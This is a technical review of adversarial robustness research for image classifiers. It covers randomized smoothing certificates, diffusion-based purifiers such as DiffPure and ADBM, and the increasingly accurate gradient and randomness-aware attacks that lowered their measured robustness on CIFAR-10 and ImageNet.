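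The table uses the best σ for each radius, but a real system has to choose σ in advance. In Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results, σ = 0.25 gave a certified accuracy of 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 0% at 1.0. With σ = 1.0, certified accuracy was 29.5% at a radius of 2.0, but clean accuracy fell to 60.0%.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) addressed this by choosing σ separately for each image. They proved that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. A second smoothed classifier picks σ, and the final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. The method outperformed earlier ways of adapting σ at most radii. On ImageNet, however, a fixed σ of 0.5 with an untuned classifier did slightly better at every radius up to 1.5.

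### The gap between ℓ2 certificates and ℓ∞ budgets

The certificate covers only changes shorter than R in the ℓ2 norm. An attacker with the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 can change all 3,072 values by 8/255, which is a change of length

(8/255) · √3,072 ≈ 1.74

With σ = 0.5, certifying this radius requires p_A to be about 0.99975, so f may mislabel only about one noisy copy in 4,000. Even perfect agreement among 10,000 copies isn't enough, because the lower bound on p_A is then only 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.60. More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but makes the images harder to classify. Sun and colleagues found that Carlini and colleagues' method at σ = 1.0 certified 7.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.75, with 48.0% clean accuracy.

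The gap is wider on ImageNet. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 color image by 4/255 produces a total change of length about 6.1, while 10,000 noisy copies at σ = 1.0 can certify a radius of at most 3.2.

A better formula cannot close this gap, because Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same p_A and p_B would give a different answer. A particular system may well be robust beyond R, but proving it would take more information than the two probabilities. Certificates for text need a different kind of noise, such as random word replacement. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) combines both kinds of noise to cover simultaneous changes to text and images.

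### Is the guarantee practical?

The guarantee applies to the vote over many noisy copies. A defender who purifies and classifies an image once, as DiffPure does, gets no certificate, and neither does one who counts a few votes without a statistical test. The certificate shows only that the answer is stable, so a wrong answer can also be certified.

Certification is slow even with one denoising step. At the speed Carlini and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, processing the 100,000 noisy copies they use for each image takes about two minutes on an A100 graphics card. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with the original smoothing method takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. The paper proposes estimating the radius with a second model instead. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying CIFAR-10 images on a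 Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer.

*LipNeXt* (2026) objects that a certificate with a 0.1% chance of error is unsuitable for security-critical uses. It favors networks that need no sampling because their design limits how fast their output can change. But the chance of error is the easier problem to fix. When all the noisy copies agree, doubling their number reduces it from 0.1% to 0.0001% for the same radius.

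In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025) reject certified purification as impractical because it needs thousands of samples per input and because an attacker can exceed the certified radius with changes people can't see. Both points are correct, and the second is decisive for the 8/255 budget, where certified accuracy is far below the accuracy adversarially trained classifiers retain under attack.

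The objection is weaker for ℓ2 attacks at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. DiffPure scored 78.6% there under AutoAttack, and Chen and colleagues certified 70.7%. A better attack could lower DiffPure's score but not the certified figure. ADP's robust accuracy, for example, fell by half within about a year of its publication. A defender with enough computing power may reasonably accept accuracy eight points lower in return for the guarantee.

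## 2023 to 2024: more accurate gradients lower the scores

DiffPure's high scores depended on the gradients that Nie and colleagues used to attack it. In 2023, two groups attacked it with more accurate gradients, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from about 71% to about 47%, well below that of adversarially trained classifiers. In 2024, a third group measured a similar accuracy using an attack that needed more compute, then retrained the diffusion model and raised the accuracy by about five percentage points.

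### Why the gradient is hard to compute

DiffPure runs a network with tens of layers 100 times, so a gradient computed through the whole process passes through thousands of layers. Kang, Song and Li (2023) point out in *DiffAttack* that such a gradient can vanish or explode.

Memory is usually the first limit on backpropagating through the denoising steps. Kang and colleagues found that ordinary backpropagation on a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images needed 14 gigabytes for five steps and 39 gigabytes for twenty. Thirty steps did not fit on a 49-gigabyte graphics card.

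The purifier is also random, so an attack that uses EOT with 20 draws needs 20 times as much computation. According to *ADBM*, an attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step runs DiffPure's network 400,000 times for a single image.

### Four ways to get a gradient

BPDA, with the identity as its stand-in, is the cheapest. But a diffusion purifier removes some patterns and keeps others, as a simplified case shows. Suppose natural images vary along two patterns, independently and with normal distributions, and s is the standard deviation along a pattern. An ideal purifier that adds noise of variance σ² multiplies any change along that pattern by

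s² / (s² + σ²)

At DiffPure's usual setting for CIFAR-10, σ² is about 0.12 relative to the unshrunk image. A change along a pattern with s = 1 keeps 90% of its size, while a change along one with s = 0.05 keeps 2%. BPDA computes gradients as if both survived in full, so the attacker uses much of the perturbation budget on changes that the purifier removes.

The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, needs little memory, but its retraced path can drift away from the original.

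Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate, a shortened purifier that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker backpropagates through the surrogate and uses the resulting gradients to attack the full purifier. For DiffPure, the surrogate used 20 steps instead of 100.

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient without storing the whole computation. The version that Kang and colleagues used works as follows:

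1. Run the purifier once and save only the image after each step.
2. Rerun the last step from its saved image and backpropagate through that step alone.
3. Free the memory and repeat for the step before, until the gradient reaches the input.

The rerun must use the same random noise as the first run. With twenty steps, this method used 2.8 gigabytes of memory instead of 39 and took almost the same time. With 1,000 steps, it used 3.9 gigabytes.

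Lee and Kim compared these methods on a version of DiffPure that takes ten denoising steps and adds no fresh noise during them, which makes it short enough for ordinary backpropagation. Using PGD with EOT, they measured 70.47% robust accuracy with adjoint gradients, 35.96% with exact gradients and 36.41% with a four-step surrogate. The adjoint gradients therefore made the purifier look almost twice as robust as the exact ones did.

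Part of the problem was how Nie and colleagues had applied the adjoint method. Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025), in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, note that the original code called the solver once for the whole path. When they called it separately for each of the 100 steps, DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 76.6% to 64.1%. Restarting from the purifier's own image at every step probably keeps errors from building up. The test used only 64 images, so the drop amounts to eight more misclassified images, but accuracy also fell on ImageNet, from 46.9% to 28.1%. Kassis and colleagues later also found outright errors in attack code.

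### What the better gradients did to earlier purifiers

Lee and Kim tested the defenses on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, using 512 images for the diffusion-based purifiers. Their PGD attack took 200 steps and averaged the gradient over 20 random draws at each step. They also tested DISCO, which predicts the clean color of each pixel from its surroundings.

| Defense | Gradient used before | Robust accuracy | Better gradient | Robust accuracy |
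|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.38% | Surrogate | 46.84% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | Surrogate | 24.06% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.91% | Exact | 33.48% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18% | Exact | 0.00% |

DiffPure's accuracy was 46.84% under attack with a 20-step surrogate, 50.12% with ten steps and 62.93% with four. Surrogates with fewer steps gave weaker attacks, so even the 20-step figure was probably somewhat too high.

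GDMP's guidance, which pulls the image back toward the input during denoising, helped the attacker. GDMP scored 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with guidance by mean squared error, and 6.88% with guidance by structural similarity. Under BPDA, which ignores the denoising steps when it computes the gradient, all three versions had scored between 74% and 76%.

Combining the two main defenses didn't help either. Putting a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier lowered its score from 69.03% to 58.24%. Nie and colleagues had reported a benefit from this combination, but they measured it with adjoint gradients.

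### Why AutoAttack did worse than PGD

AutoAttack is normally a stronger test than plain PGD, but Lee and Kim found the opposite for diffusion purifiers. With surrogate gradients, DiffPure scored 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT. The comparison slightly favored PGD, which ran for 200 steps while AutoAttack ran for 100.

The main cause is probably AutoAttack's automatic step size. AutoAttack shortens its steps when the loss stops improving, which works well if the loss reliably measures progress. With a random purifier, the loss also rises and falls by chance, so AutoAttack may shorten its steps too early, while PGD keeps a fixed step size. *ADBM* suggests this explanation without testing it directly, but it fits Lee and Kim's finding that the gap widened as the purifier added more noise.

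*ADBM* compared the two attacks using exact gradients and still found a gap, so the surrogate did not cause it. A five-step DiffPure scored 62.7% under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD with EOT. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, the scores were much closer, at 63.9% and 60.8%.

A random purifier can also make an attack appear successful before it works reliably. Kang and colleagues note that an image misclassified on one run may be classified correctly on the next, so their attack keeps changing images that the system has already misclassified.

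Lee and Kim recommend testing diffusion purifiers with PGD and EOT instead of AutoAttack, and backpropagating through the full defense. If this takes too much memory, they prefer a surrogate over the adjoint method. Checkpointing solves the memory problem, but the computation is still slow. Lee and Kim estimated that one PGD experiment with only 30 network runs per gradient would take almost ten days on an A100 graphics card.

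### A purifier with several rounds

Lee and Kim also used their attack to design a better purifier. They had found that repeated purification raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, and that starting with little noise helped. Their version for CIFAR-10 cleans each image in eight rounds: four with 30 steps of noise, two with 50 and two with 125. It then averages the classifier's output over ten complete runs.

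The new purifier's robust accuracy was 55.82%, nine points above DiffPure's, with about the same clean accuracy. The best comparable adversarially trained classifier scored 63.38% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet at 4/255, the purifier scored 42.15% and adversarial training scored 39.11%, but the PGD attack ran for only 20 steps.

These scores are less certain than the lower ones for DiffPure. One run of the CIFAR-10 purifier takes 470 denoising steps, so its ten runs take 4,700. The most effective surrogate that Lee and Kim found for this purifier had only seven steps, spread over three rounds. Their results for DiffPure suggest that such a rough approximation weakens the attack, so a closer approximation might well lower the 55.82%.

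### DiffAttack: adding a loss at intermediate steps

Kang and colleagues combined checkpointing with a second idea, aimed at vanishing gradients. An ordinary attack measures its success only at the classifier's output, after the whole denoising process. DiffAttack also measures it along the way, by looking for an input that will

maximize L + λ · (average distance between x(t) and x′(t))

L is the usual classification loss, x(t) is the input after noising to level t, and x′(t) is the image at the same level during denoising. The average is over noise levels spread evenly across the process. Driving the two images apart makes the purifier reconstruct the input badly, and the gradient from an early denoising step passes through fewer layers. Kang and colleagues considered putting a classifier at each step instead, but it would have needed training on noisy images at every level, which required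 too much computation.

| Dataset, budget and classifier | DiffPure, adjoint attack | DiffPure, DiffAttack | Adversarial training, as compared by Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, WideResNet-28-10 | 70.64% | 46.88% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5, WideResNet-28-10 | 78.58% | 64.06% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255, ResNet-50 | 40.93% | 28.13% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255, DeiT-S | 43.18% | 32.81% | 35.5% |

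DiffPure lost its lead in every row. The ℓ2 result of 64.06% is also relevant to the value of certificates, because it is below the 70.7% that Chen and colleagues certified at the same budget. But Lee and Kim measured 79.45% in the ℓ2 setting with PGD, so the two attacks give very different results.

The DiffAttack scores may be less precise than they look. Kang and colleagues report testing on 512 images and averaging over three random seeds, yet all four scores in the table are multiples of 1/64. This suggests a sample of 64 images, which would give a standard error of about six points. The drop at 8/255 is too large for sampling error to explain.

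It is also unclear how much the new loss contributed. The attack on CIFAR-10 was strongest at λ = 1, leaving DiffPure at 46.88%, compared with 54.69% at λ = 0.1 and 53.12% at λ = 10. There was no test at λ = 0, which would have removed the new loss. PGD reached 46.84% without the new loss, using only surrogate gradients. Because DiffAttack uses AutoAttack's adjustable steps, the extra loss may mainly have made up for AutoAttack's weakness against random defenses.

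Kang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the loss works, but it is too weak to do so at DiffPure's settings with a full 8/255 perturbation. The theorem bounds the difference between the distributions of noised and reconstructed images by the error in the diffusion model's score plus several other terms, so that a large difference would imply a large score error. However, the measure of difference can never exceed 1, and one of the other terms is already about 1.4. The bound therefore holds whatever the score error is, which leaves only the experiments as support for the loss.

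### ADBM's evaluation of DiffPure

*ADBM* tested DiffPure with exact gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step, and compared the result with earlier figures at the same budget.

| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.4% |
| AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 71.3% |
| An earlier attack with exact gradients but too few steps or draws | 53.5% |
| PGD with surrogate gradients | 51.1% |
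| PGD with exact gradients | 45.8% |

The surrogate figure is higher than the 46.84% above because it comes from a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16. DiffAttack had lowered DiffPure's score with that classifier to 45.3%, almost the same as the score under PGD with exact gradients.

Doubling the number of draws or attack steps made no real difference, so this attack had reached its limit, but a different kind of attack could still lower the score further. Several later works examined the purifier's randomness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), one of these, reports that the score fell further, to 16.8%, when another group controlled for that randomness.

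### ADBM's repair: training on attacked images

DiffPure uses a diffusion model that has learned to restore noised clean images, but under attack it receives noised adversarial ones. ADBM, short for Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model, instead teaches the diffusion model to start from a noised adversarial image and end at the clean one. During training, the image at noise level t is

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε + c(t) · d

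The first two terms are the same as in an ordinary diffusion model. In the last one, d is an adversarial perturbation, which fades out as denoising proceeds:

c(t) = α(t*) · (1 − α(t)) / (√α(t) · (1 − α(t*)))

At t = t*, c equals √α(t*), so the full perturbation is present, shrunk along with the image, and by t = 0 it is gone. With DiffPure's t* of 0.1, c falls from 0.95 to about 0.26 by the halfway point. The formula has this form so that the denoising steps don't require d, which the defender cannot see.

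The network learns to predict the noise plus the matching share of the perturbation:

minimize ‖ε_θ(x(t), t) − ε − c(t) · d / √(1 − α(t))‖²

Subtracting the diffusion model's prediction then removes both the noise and the perturbation d. To produce d, the trainer runs three steps of PGD through the diffusion model and a fixed classifier. It keeps the noise and the timestep t fixed within each training step to avoid averaging over many random draws. Fine-tuning an existing diffusion model this way takes about a tenth as many training steps as the original training.

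The table compares ADBM with DiffPure and an adversarially trained classifier. Both purifiers used five denoising steps without fresh noise and were tested against PGD with exact gradients, while the adversarially trained classifier was tested against AutoAttack.

| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ1 12 | ℓ2 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
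| Adversarial training for ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |

ADBM improved on DiffPure under all three attacks, although it was trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations. It still scored 23 points below adversarial training under the ℓ∞ attack, but far above it under the other two. Under the stronger evaluation, these results still support the original argument for purification, that it handles unfamiliar attacks better, but not the claim that it beats adversarial training against the attacks used in that training.

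Retraining makes purification less convenient because it requires adversarial examples and a classifier to produce them, but the resulting model can be reused with a different classifier. An ADBM model trained with WideResNet-70-16 averaged 52.9% over the three attacks when placed in front of a smaller WideResNet, compared with 53.1% for one trained with the smaller classifier. ADBM is also faster than the original DiffPure, taking 0.25 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on an RTX 3090 graphics card instead of 4.4. With one denoising step, its average fell only from 53.5% to 52.8%.

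*ADBM* also proves that if the training loss reached zero, one denoising step would restore the clean image exactly. The loss cannot reach zero in practice, because a noisy image is usually consistent with more than one clean original. An attacker can also choose a perturbation that targets the trained purifier.

The gain of about five points comes from ADBM's own evaluation, and the attack used there leaves open the same question about randomness as it does for DiffPure. *DBLP* (2025) also builds a bridge from adversarial to clean images, using a faster type of diffusion model, and reports purifying an ImageNet image in 0.2 seconds.

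## 2024 to 2025: how much of the robustness is randomness

By 2024, attacks with exact gradients had lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 46% at 8/255. The remaining robustness might come from removing the perturbation, or from random noise that keeps the attacker from finding an effective one. Two research groups separated these effects by letting the attacker know the noise in advance, and robust accuracy fell to between 17% and 24%. Randomness can also help the attacker, who can resubmit an image that failed and get a new draw of the noise.

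### When the attacker knows the noise

DiffPure adds noise once at the start and again at every denoising step. Nie and colleagues found a 30-point gap in robust accuracy between versions with and without noise in the denoising steps, but most of that gap came from weak attacks. With exact gradients, *ADBM* measured robust accuracy of 45.8% with that noise and 41.2% without it.

In both of those tests the attacker didn't know the initial noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed that protection too in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. They ran DiffPure with a smaller diffusion network and attacked it on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Their standard attack was PGD with exact gradients, 20 steps and ten draws per step.

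| What the attacker knows besides the weights | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None of the noise | 47.3% |
| The initial noise | 45.4% |
| The noise in the denoising steps | 35.3% |
| All of the noise | 16.8% |

Either source of noise preserved much of the robustness score as long as the attacker didn't know that noise. When Liu and colleagues removed the noise from the denoising steps, an attacker who knew the initial noise could defeat the purifier almost completely.

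These results count against the idea that added noise removes the perturbation. The theorem of Nie and colleagues compares distributions over random noise. But once the noise is fixed, adding it shifts the clean and attacked images by the same amount, so their difference is unchanged apart from the slight shrinking.

A real attacker would know the noise only by learning the random number generator's seed. The 16.8% therefore measures how the purifier performs without its randomness and does not predict its accuracy in use.

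Liu and colleagues also compared the directions the attacks took. When the attacker knew the noise, the attack moved in a direction where the loss rose steeply. The EOT attack moved in a different direction, where the loss rose only moderately. Averaging over more draws turned the EOT attack toward the steep direction and lowered accuracy, but each additional draw had a smaller effect. The purifier leaves steep directions in place and makes them hard to find, whereas adversarial training flattens the loss in all directions.

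In another test, the attacker knew 128 possible noise settings and averaged over all of them. The loss rose much less than when the attacker targeted one known setting. Liu and colleagues took this as evidence that no single direction works for every draw. But the test used a one-step perturbation scaled up to different sizes, so it is weak evidence about what a longer attack might find.

An earlier study, *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), had concluded nearly the opposite, that most of DiffPure's robustness came from denoising. It reported that DiffPure scored 88% with random noise and still scored 67% with fixed noise. But the study fixed only the initial noise, which lowered the purifier's score by just two points in Liu and colleagues' test. Its attack was also weak, since Nie and colleagues had already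 brought DiffPure down to 70.6%.

Liu and colleagues also found an error in AutoAttack's version for random defenses. The code accepted an image as adversarial after a single misclassification, even if the system usually classified it correctly. When they tested each candidate 20 times and kept the one with the lowest accuracy, DiffPure's score fell from 62.1% to 56.3%, close to the 56.0% under PGD. This error may explain more of AutoAttack's poor performance against diffusion purifiers than its automatic step size.

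### What purification does to an image

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* reports that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean ones, contrary to the common assumption that it moves them closer. The average ℓ2 distance from the clean image rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and structural similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The same thing happened when the perturbation was random noise instead of an attack.

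The purifier's own noise causes most of this change. Two runs on the same image altered it in quite different directions, with an average correlation of 0.22. With the noise fixed, the purifier moved neighboring images in nearly the same direction, with a correlation of 0.93. It also drew them closer together, reducing their distance from their common center from about 1.0 to 0.24.

To see how much of a perturbation d survives, one therefore has to compare the purified attacked image with the purified clean image, using the same noise for both. The paper calls the result the compression rate:

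‖g(x + d) − g(x)‖ / ‖d‖

At DiffPure's usual noise level, the average rate for random perturbations was 0.23. The purifier removes most of a random perturbation, but it also changes the rest of the image.

The purifier scored 23.7% at 8/255 when the noise was fixed and known to the attacker, compared with 59.3% under PGD with EOT. On ImageNet at 4/255, it scored 29.5% with fixed noise and 59.0% with random noise. The ImageNet attacks used BPDA, so exact gradients would probably lower both scores.

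The compression rate, combined with the size of the perturbation needed to fool the classifier alone, predicts the fixed-noise scores fairly well. The prediction doesn't require attacking the purifier.

| Purifier on CIFAR-10, noise fixed | Compression rate | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial noise, then random denoising (DiffPure) | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Random denoising without initial noise | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
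| Initial noise, then denoising without fresh noise | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

Leaving out the initial noise made the purifier more robust in this test, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that noise washes out the adversarial perturbation. According to the paper, most of the compression happens in the denoising steps. An attacker can favor patterns that these steps preserve, which may be why two of the three predictions are too high.

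The gap between 23.7% and 59.3% arises because the attack is poorly matched to the random draw the defender uses. Perturbations made for two different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08. EOT raised the correlation with the best attack on a given draw to 0.17. The paper describes EOT as a transfer attack because the attacker targets an average over many draws, while the defender classifies just one.

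### Where the two groups disagree

Both groups found that most of the measured robustness depends on randomness. Their fixed-noise scores, 16.8% and 23.7%, are reasonably close for separate implementations. But *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* treats the contribution of randomness as gradient masking and recommends purifiers that compress strongly without randomness. Liu and colleagues consider randomness a form of protection that defenders could increase. When they added extra random steps to DiffPure, robust accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 89.3% to 85.3%.

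Liu and colleagues also tried to make the purifier remove more of the perturbation. Their method, Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT), appeared a few months before ADBM and also fine-tunes the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations. It works as follows:

1. Noise a training image, clean it in one step, and adjust a perturbation d to increase a fixed classifier's error. Do this five times.
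2. Replace the entries of d with Gaussian random numbers in the same rank order, so that the largest entry gets the largest number. Call the result ε_d.
3. Mix ε_d with ordinary noise and train the diffusion model to recover the clean image.

The training image at noise level t is

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · (√(1 − λ²) · ε + λ · ε_d)

where λ, which is at most 0.3, sets the share of adversarial noise. The second step keeps the pattern of the perturbation but gives it the distribution of values that a diffusion model expects.

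ADDT raised DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.9% to 55.8% under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step. Fine-tuning the smaller diffusion network on clean images instead did not improve accuracy, so the gain came from the adversarial patterns. ADDT also helped when the attacker knew the noise, which suggests that the purifier had become better at removing perturbations. On ImageNet, robust accuracy rose only from 35.3% to 35.8%, too little to distinguish from chance.

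### DiffHammer: attacking the draws that share a weakness

If EOT misses perturbations that would fool most random draws, a better attack could remove much of the protection that randomness provides. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack designed to look for such perturbations.

They divide a purifier's possible draws into two sets. The vulnerable set is the largest group of draws that a single perturbation can fool. The remaining draws resist that perturbation, though other perturbations may fool some of them. EOT averages gradients over both sets, and the gradients from the two sets can point in different directions. Suppose one perturbation fools 60% of draws and the opposite perturbation fools the other 40%. The gradients then mostly cancel, even though an attacker who ignored the 40% could fool the other 60%.

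DiffHammer repeats four steps:

1. Run the purifier ten times on the current image, and compute the classifier's gradient at each purified image.
2. Use these gradients to estimate which draws a single perturbation could fool together, and give those draws more weight.
3. Combine the weighted gradients and backpropagate them through one representative draw.
4. Update the image, then start again with fresh draws.

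The third step avoids about nine-tenths of the compute-heavy backpropagation. It assumes that different draws respond similarly to small input changes. This is only roughly true, but backpropagating through all ten draws made the attack on DiffPure only 3.5 points stronger.

Wang, Fu and colleagues tested the attack on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, purifying each attacked image ten times. The table gives the average accuracy over the ten purifications and the worst-case robustness, which is the share of images classified correctly all ten times.

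| Purifier | Attack | Average accuracy | Correct on all ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | None | 91.0% | 76.6% |
| DiffPure | PGD with EOT | 52.7% | 31.1% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 42.5% | 22.7% |
| GDMP | None | 93.3% | 83.8% |
| GDMP | PGD with EOT | 49.4% | 36.9% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 41.6% | 27.5% |

DiffHammer lowered DiffPure's average accuracy to 42.5%, ten points below PGD's result, so EOT had missed some shared weaknesses. But 42.5% is well above the 17% to 24% that the other two groups measured with known noise. Some of that difference could be due to the gradients, which Wang, Fu and colleagues computed through a shortened version of the purifier. On this evidence, unpredictable noise still gives some protection against an attacker who has only one attempt.

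### Repeated attempts

An attacker with more than one attempt can simply submit the same image again and wait for an unlucky draw. Lucas and colleagues call this the nag factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If the system makes an error on 10% of draws, the chance of at least one error in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The retries require no gradients or knowledge of the system, only a way to see whether an attempt worked.

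Average accuracy alone doesn't reveal this risk. If two purifiers each make errors on 10% of draws, a test with one draw per image gives both 90%. But if the first is equally likely to fail on every image, only 35% of images survive ten attempts, while 90% survive if the second always fails on the same 10% of images. Wang, Fu and colleagues prove that the usual estimate tends to overstate robustness when the tester uses no more draws than the attacker has attempts, and recommend using at least as many.

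DiffPure falls between these extremes. For 46% of the images, the attack worked on some draws but not on others. Even without an attack, the system misclassified 23% of images at least once in ten draws, so an attacker can sometimes succeed by submitting the unaltered image repeatedly.

A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so retrying an image cannot lower the classifier's robust accuracy. One such classifier, adversarially trained, had a robust accuracy of 60.0% in the same experiments. With DiffPure in front of it, average robust accuracy fell to about 52%, and only about 35% of images were classified correctly on all ten attempts.

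Retries are realistic when each attempt takes little effort, failure carries little risk and one success is enough. Wang, Fu and colleagues give the example of a laboratory whose face-recognition login allows five attempts. Someone trying to get a banned image past an upload filter may have many more, especially with several accounts. Unlimited retries are a stronger assumption, because a system can lock accounts or block repeated copies of an image. Retries also help less when the attacker needs the classifier to fail at a particular moment.

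Noise the attacker cannot predict can be real protection, much like a secret key, but it works against retries only if the error rate per draw is very low. To keep the chance of at least one error below 5% for a given image, the rate must be under about 0.5% for ten attempts and 0.005% for a thousand. DiffPure's average error rate was 9% on clean images and 57% under DiffHammer.

The defender could stop simple retries by using the same noise every time, but an attacker who learned that noise could tailor the attack to it. The defender could instead compute the noise from the image and a secret key, so that identical copies always get the same answer, but the attacker could then get new noise by changing one pixel slightly. A majority vote over many noise samples is more promising, because it makes errors rarer on images that the purifier usually gets right.

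## 2025: DiffBreak tests repeated draws, majority votes and smooth perturbations

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis and colleagues argued that earlier tests had overrated diffusion purifiers because the attack code computed faulty gradients and most tests purified each attacked image only once. They corrected the code, scored each image over several draws, and tested a defense that takes a majority vote over the draws. Under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with DiffPure, every draw was classified correctly for 17.19% of images, and the majority vote was correct for 39.45%. A second attack, which makes smooth changes under a perceptual limit instead of a pixel budget, reduced accuracy to at most 3.13% even with voting.

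### Errors in the attack code

In theory, checkpointing, which reruns the purifier's steps to save memory, gives exact gradients. Kassis and colleagues found four problems in existing attacks, and measured most of them by comparing gradients on one CIFAR-10 image:

- Too few draws. Earlier attacks usually averaged 10 to 20 random draws per gradient. Averages from repeated batches kept getting more consistent until each batch had about 64 draws.
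- Mismatched times. The code that ran the purifier and the code that reran it stored the noise level t in different number formats, so rounding errors built up and the network received slightly different values. With DiffPure's usual 100 steps, the error was as large as the correct gradient.
- Noise not reproduced. Standard checkpointing saves the images but not the noise, so the rerun uses different noise. This hardly matters for DiffPure, because noise simply added to an image drops out of the derivative. It can matter for GDMP, whose guidance also depends on the noise.
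- Missing guidance gradients. Through GDMP's guidance, the attacker's image affects every step directly, but earlier code followed only its effect on the starting point. The guidance is itself a gradient, and standard software doesn't keep what is needed to differentiate it again unless told to. After 36 steps, the error was more than 10,000 times as large as the correct gradient.

DiffBreak found another fault in the code of DiffHammer, the attack by Wang and colleagues. The code ran the purifier in small steps but computed gradients as if the steps had been larger.

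Correcting these errors changed DiffPure's single-draw score less than might be expected. Under the corrected attack, which used 128 draws per gradient and only ten steps, DiffPure scored 48.05%, compared with 48.28% under Lee and Kim's surrogate and 46.88% under DiffAttack. The surrogate had avoided the checkpointing errors because it is short enough for ordinary backpropagation. The missing guidance gradients mattered for GDMP, whose score fell from 24.53% to 19.53%.

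### Scores over many draws

The main tests used 256 images from each dataset and ran AutoAttack for up to 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, Kassis and colleagues used ten draws at each step, both to compute the gradient and to check whether the attack had worked. On ImageNet, they used 16 draws for the gradient and eight for the check. An attack succeeded under the worst-case measure if any draw was misclassified, and under the majority vote if more than half were.

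| Purifier and classifier | Clean, one draw | Worst case under attack | Clean, majority vote | Majority vote under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: DiffPure, WideResNet-70-16 | 89.06% | 17.19% | 91.02% | 39.45% |
| CIFAR-10: GDMP, WideResNet-70-16 | 91.80% | 7.03% | 92.19% | 16.8% |
| ImageNet: DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | 74.22% | 12.11% | 77.02% | 29.69% |
| ImageNet: DiffPure, DeiT-S | 73.63% | 21.09% | 77.34% | 32.81% |
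| ImageNet: GDMP, DeiT-S | 69.14% | 20.70% | 75.0% | 32.83% |

The paper gives no error bars for these scores. With 256 images, the standard error is two to three points.

The worst-case scores come from a stricter test than the phrase "ten draws" implies. The attack checks ten new draws after every step and stops at the first error, so an image may have to be classified correctly on 1,000 draws. If each draw had a 0.5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 5% in ten draws but more than 99% in 1,000. An attacker preparing an image on a private copy of the system may therefore stop because of one unlucky draw. The defender's system uses its own noise and probably won't repeat the error.

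Two other results suggest this effect is large. Under BPDA, a weak attack on diffusion purifiers, DiffPure scored 72.27% by majority vote but 32.81% in the worst case. In another test on the same classifier, Kassis and colleagues ran the attack for 20 steps and checked only the final image, using 20 draws. DiffPure classified 35.16% of images correctly on every draw, about twice the figure in the table, though the shorter attack may explain part of the difference.

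Still, when the attack used 128 draws at every step, worst-case robustness was 17.58%, almost the same as with ten. About one image in six was therefore never misclassified in up to 12,800 draws.

### What a majority vote can and cannot fix

The table shows how often an attacker would succeed against one image, assuming draws are independent and equally likely to be wrong.

| Error rate per draw | At least one error in 10 draws | Wrong majority of 10 | Wrong majority of 128 |
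|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.015% | almost never |
| 40% | 99.4% | 17% | about 1% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 63% | about 99% |

Voting almost eliminates occasional errors, but once an attack makes most draws wrong, more votes make the wrong answer more certain. Its effectiveness therefore depends on how many images the attacker can raise above a 50% error rate.

For DiffPure, accuracy under attack rose from 35.16% with one draw to 39.45% with a majority vote over ten draws and 47.72% with a vote over 128. For GDMP, it rose from 8.59% to 16.8% and 32.81%. The defense improved even though the attack on the 128-draw vote also used 128 draws for its gradients, which gave the attacker better information.

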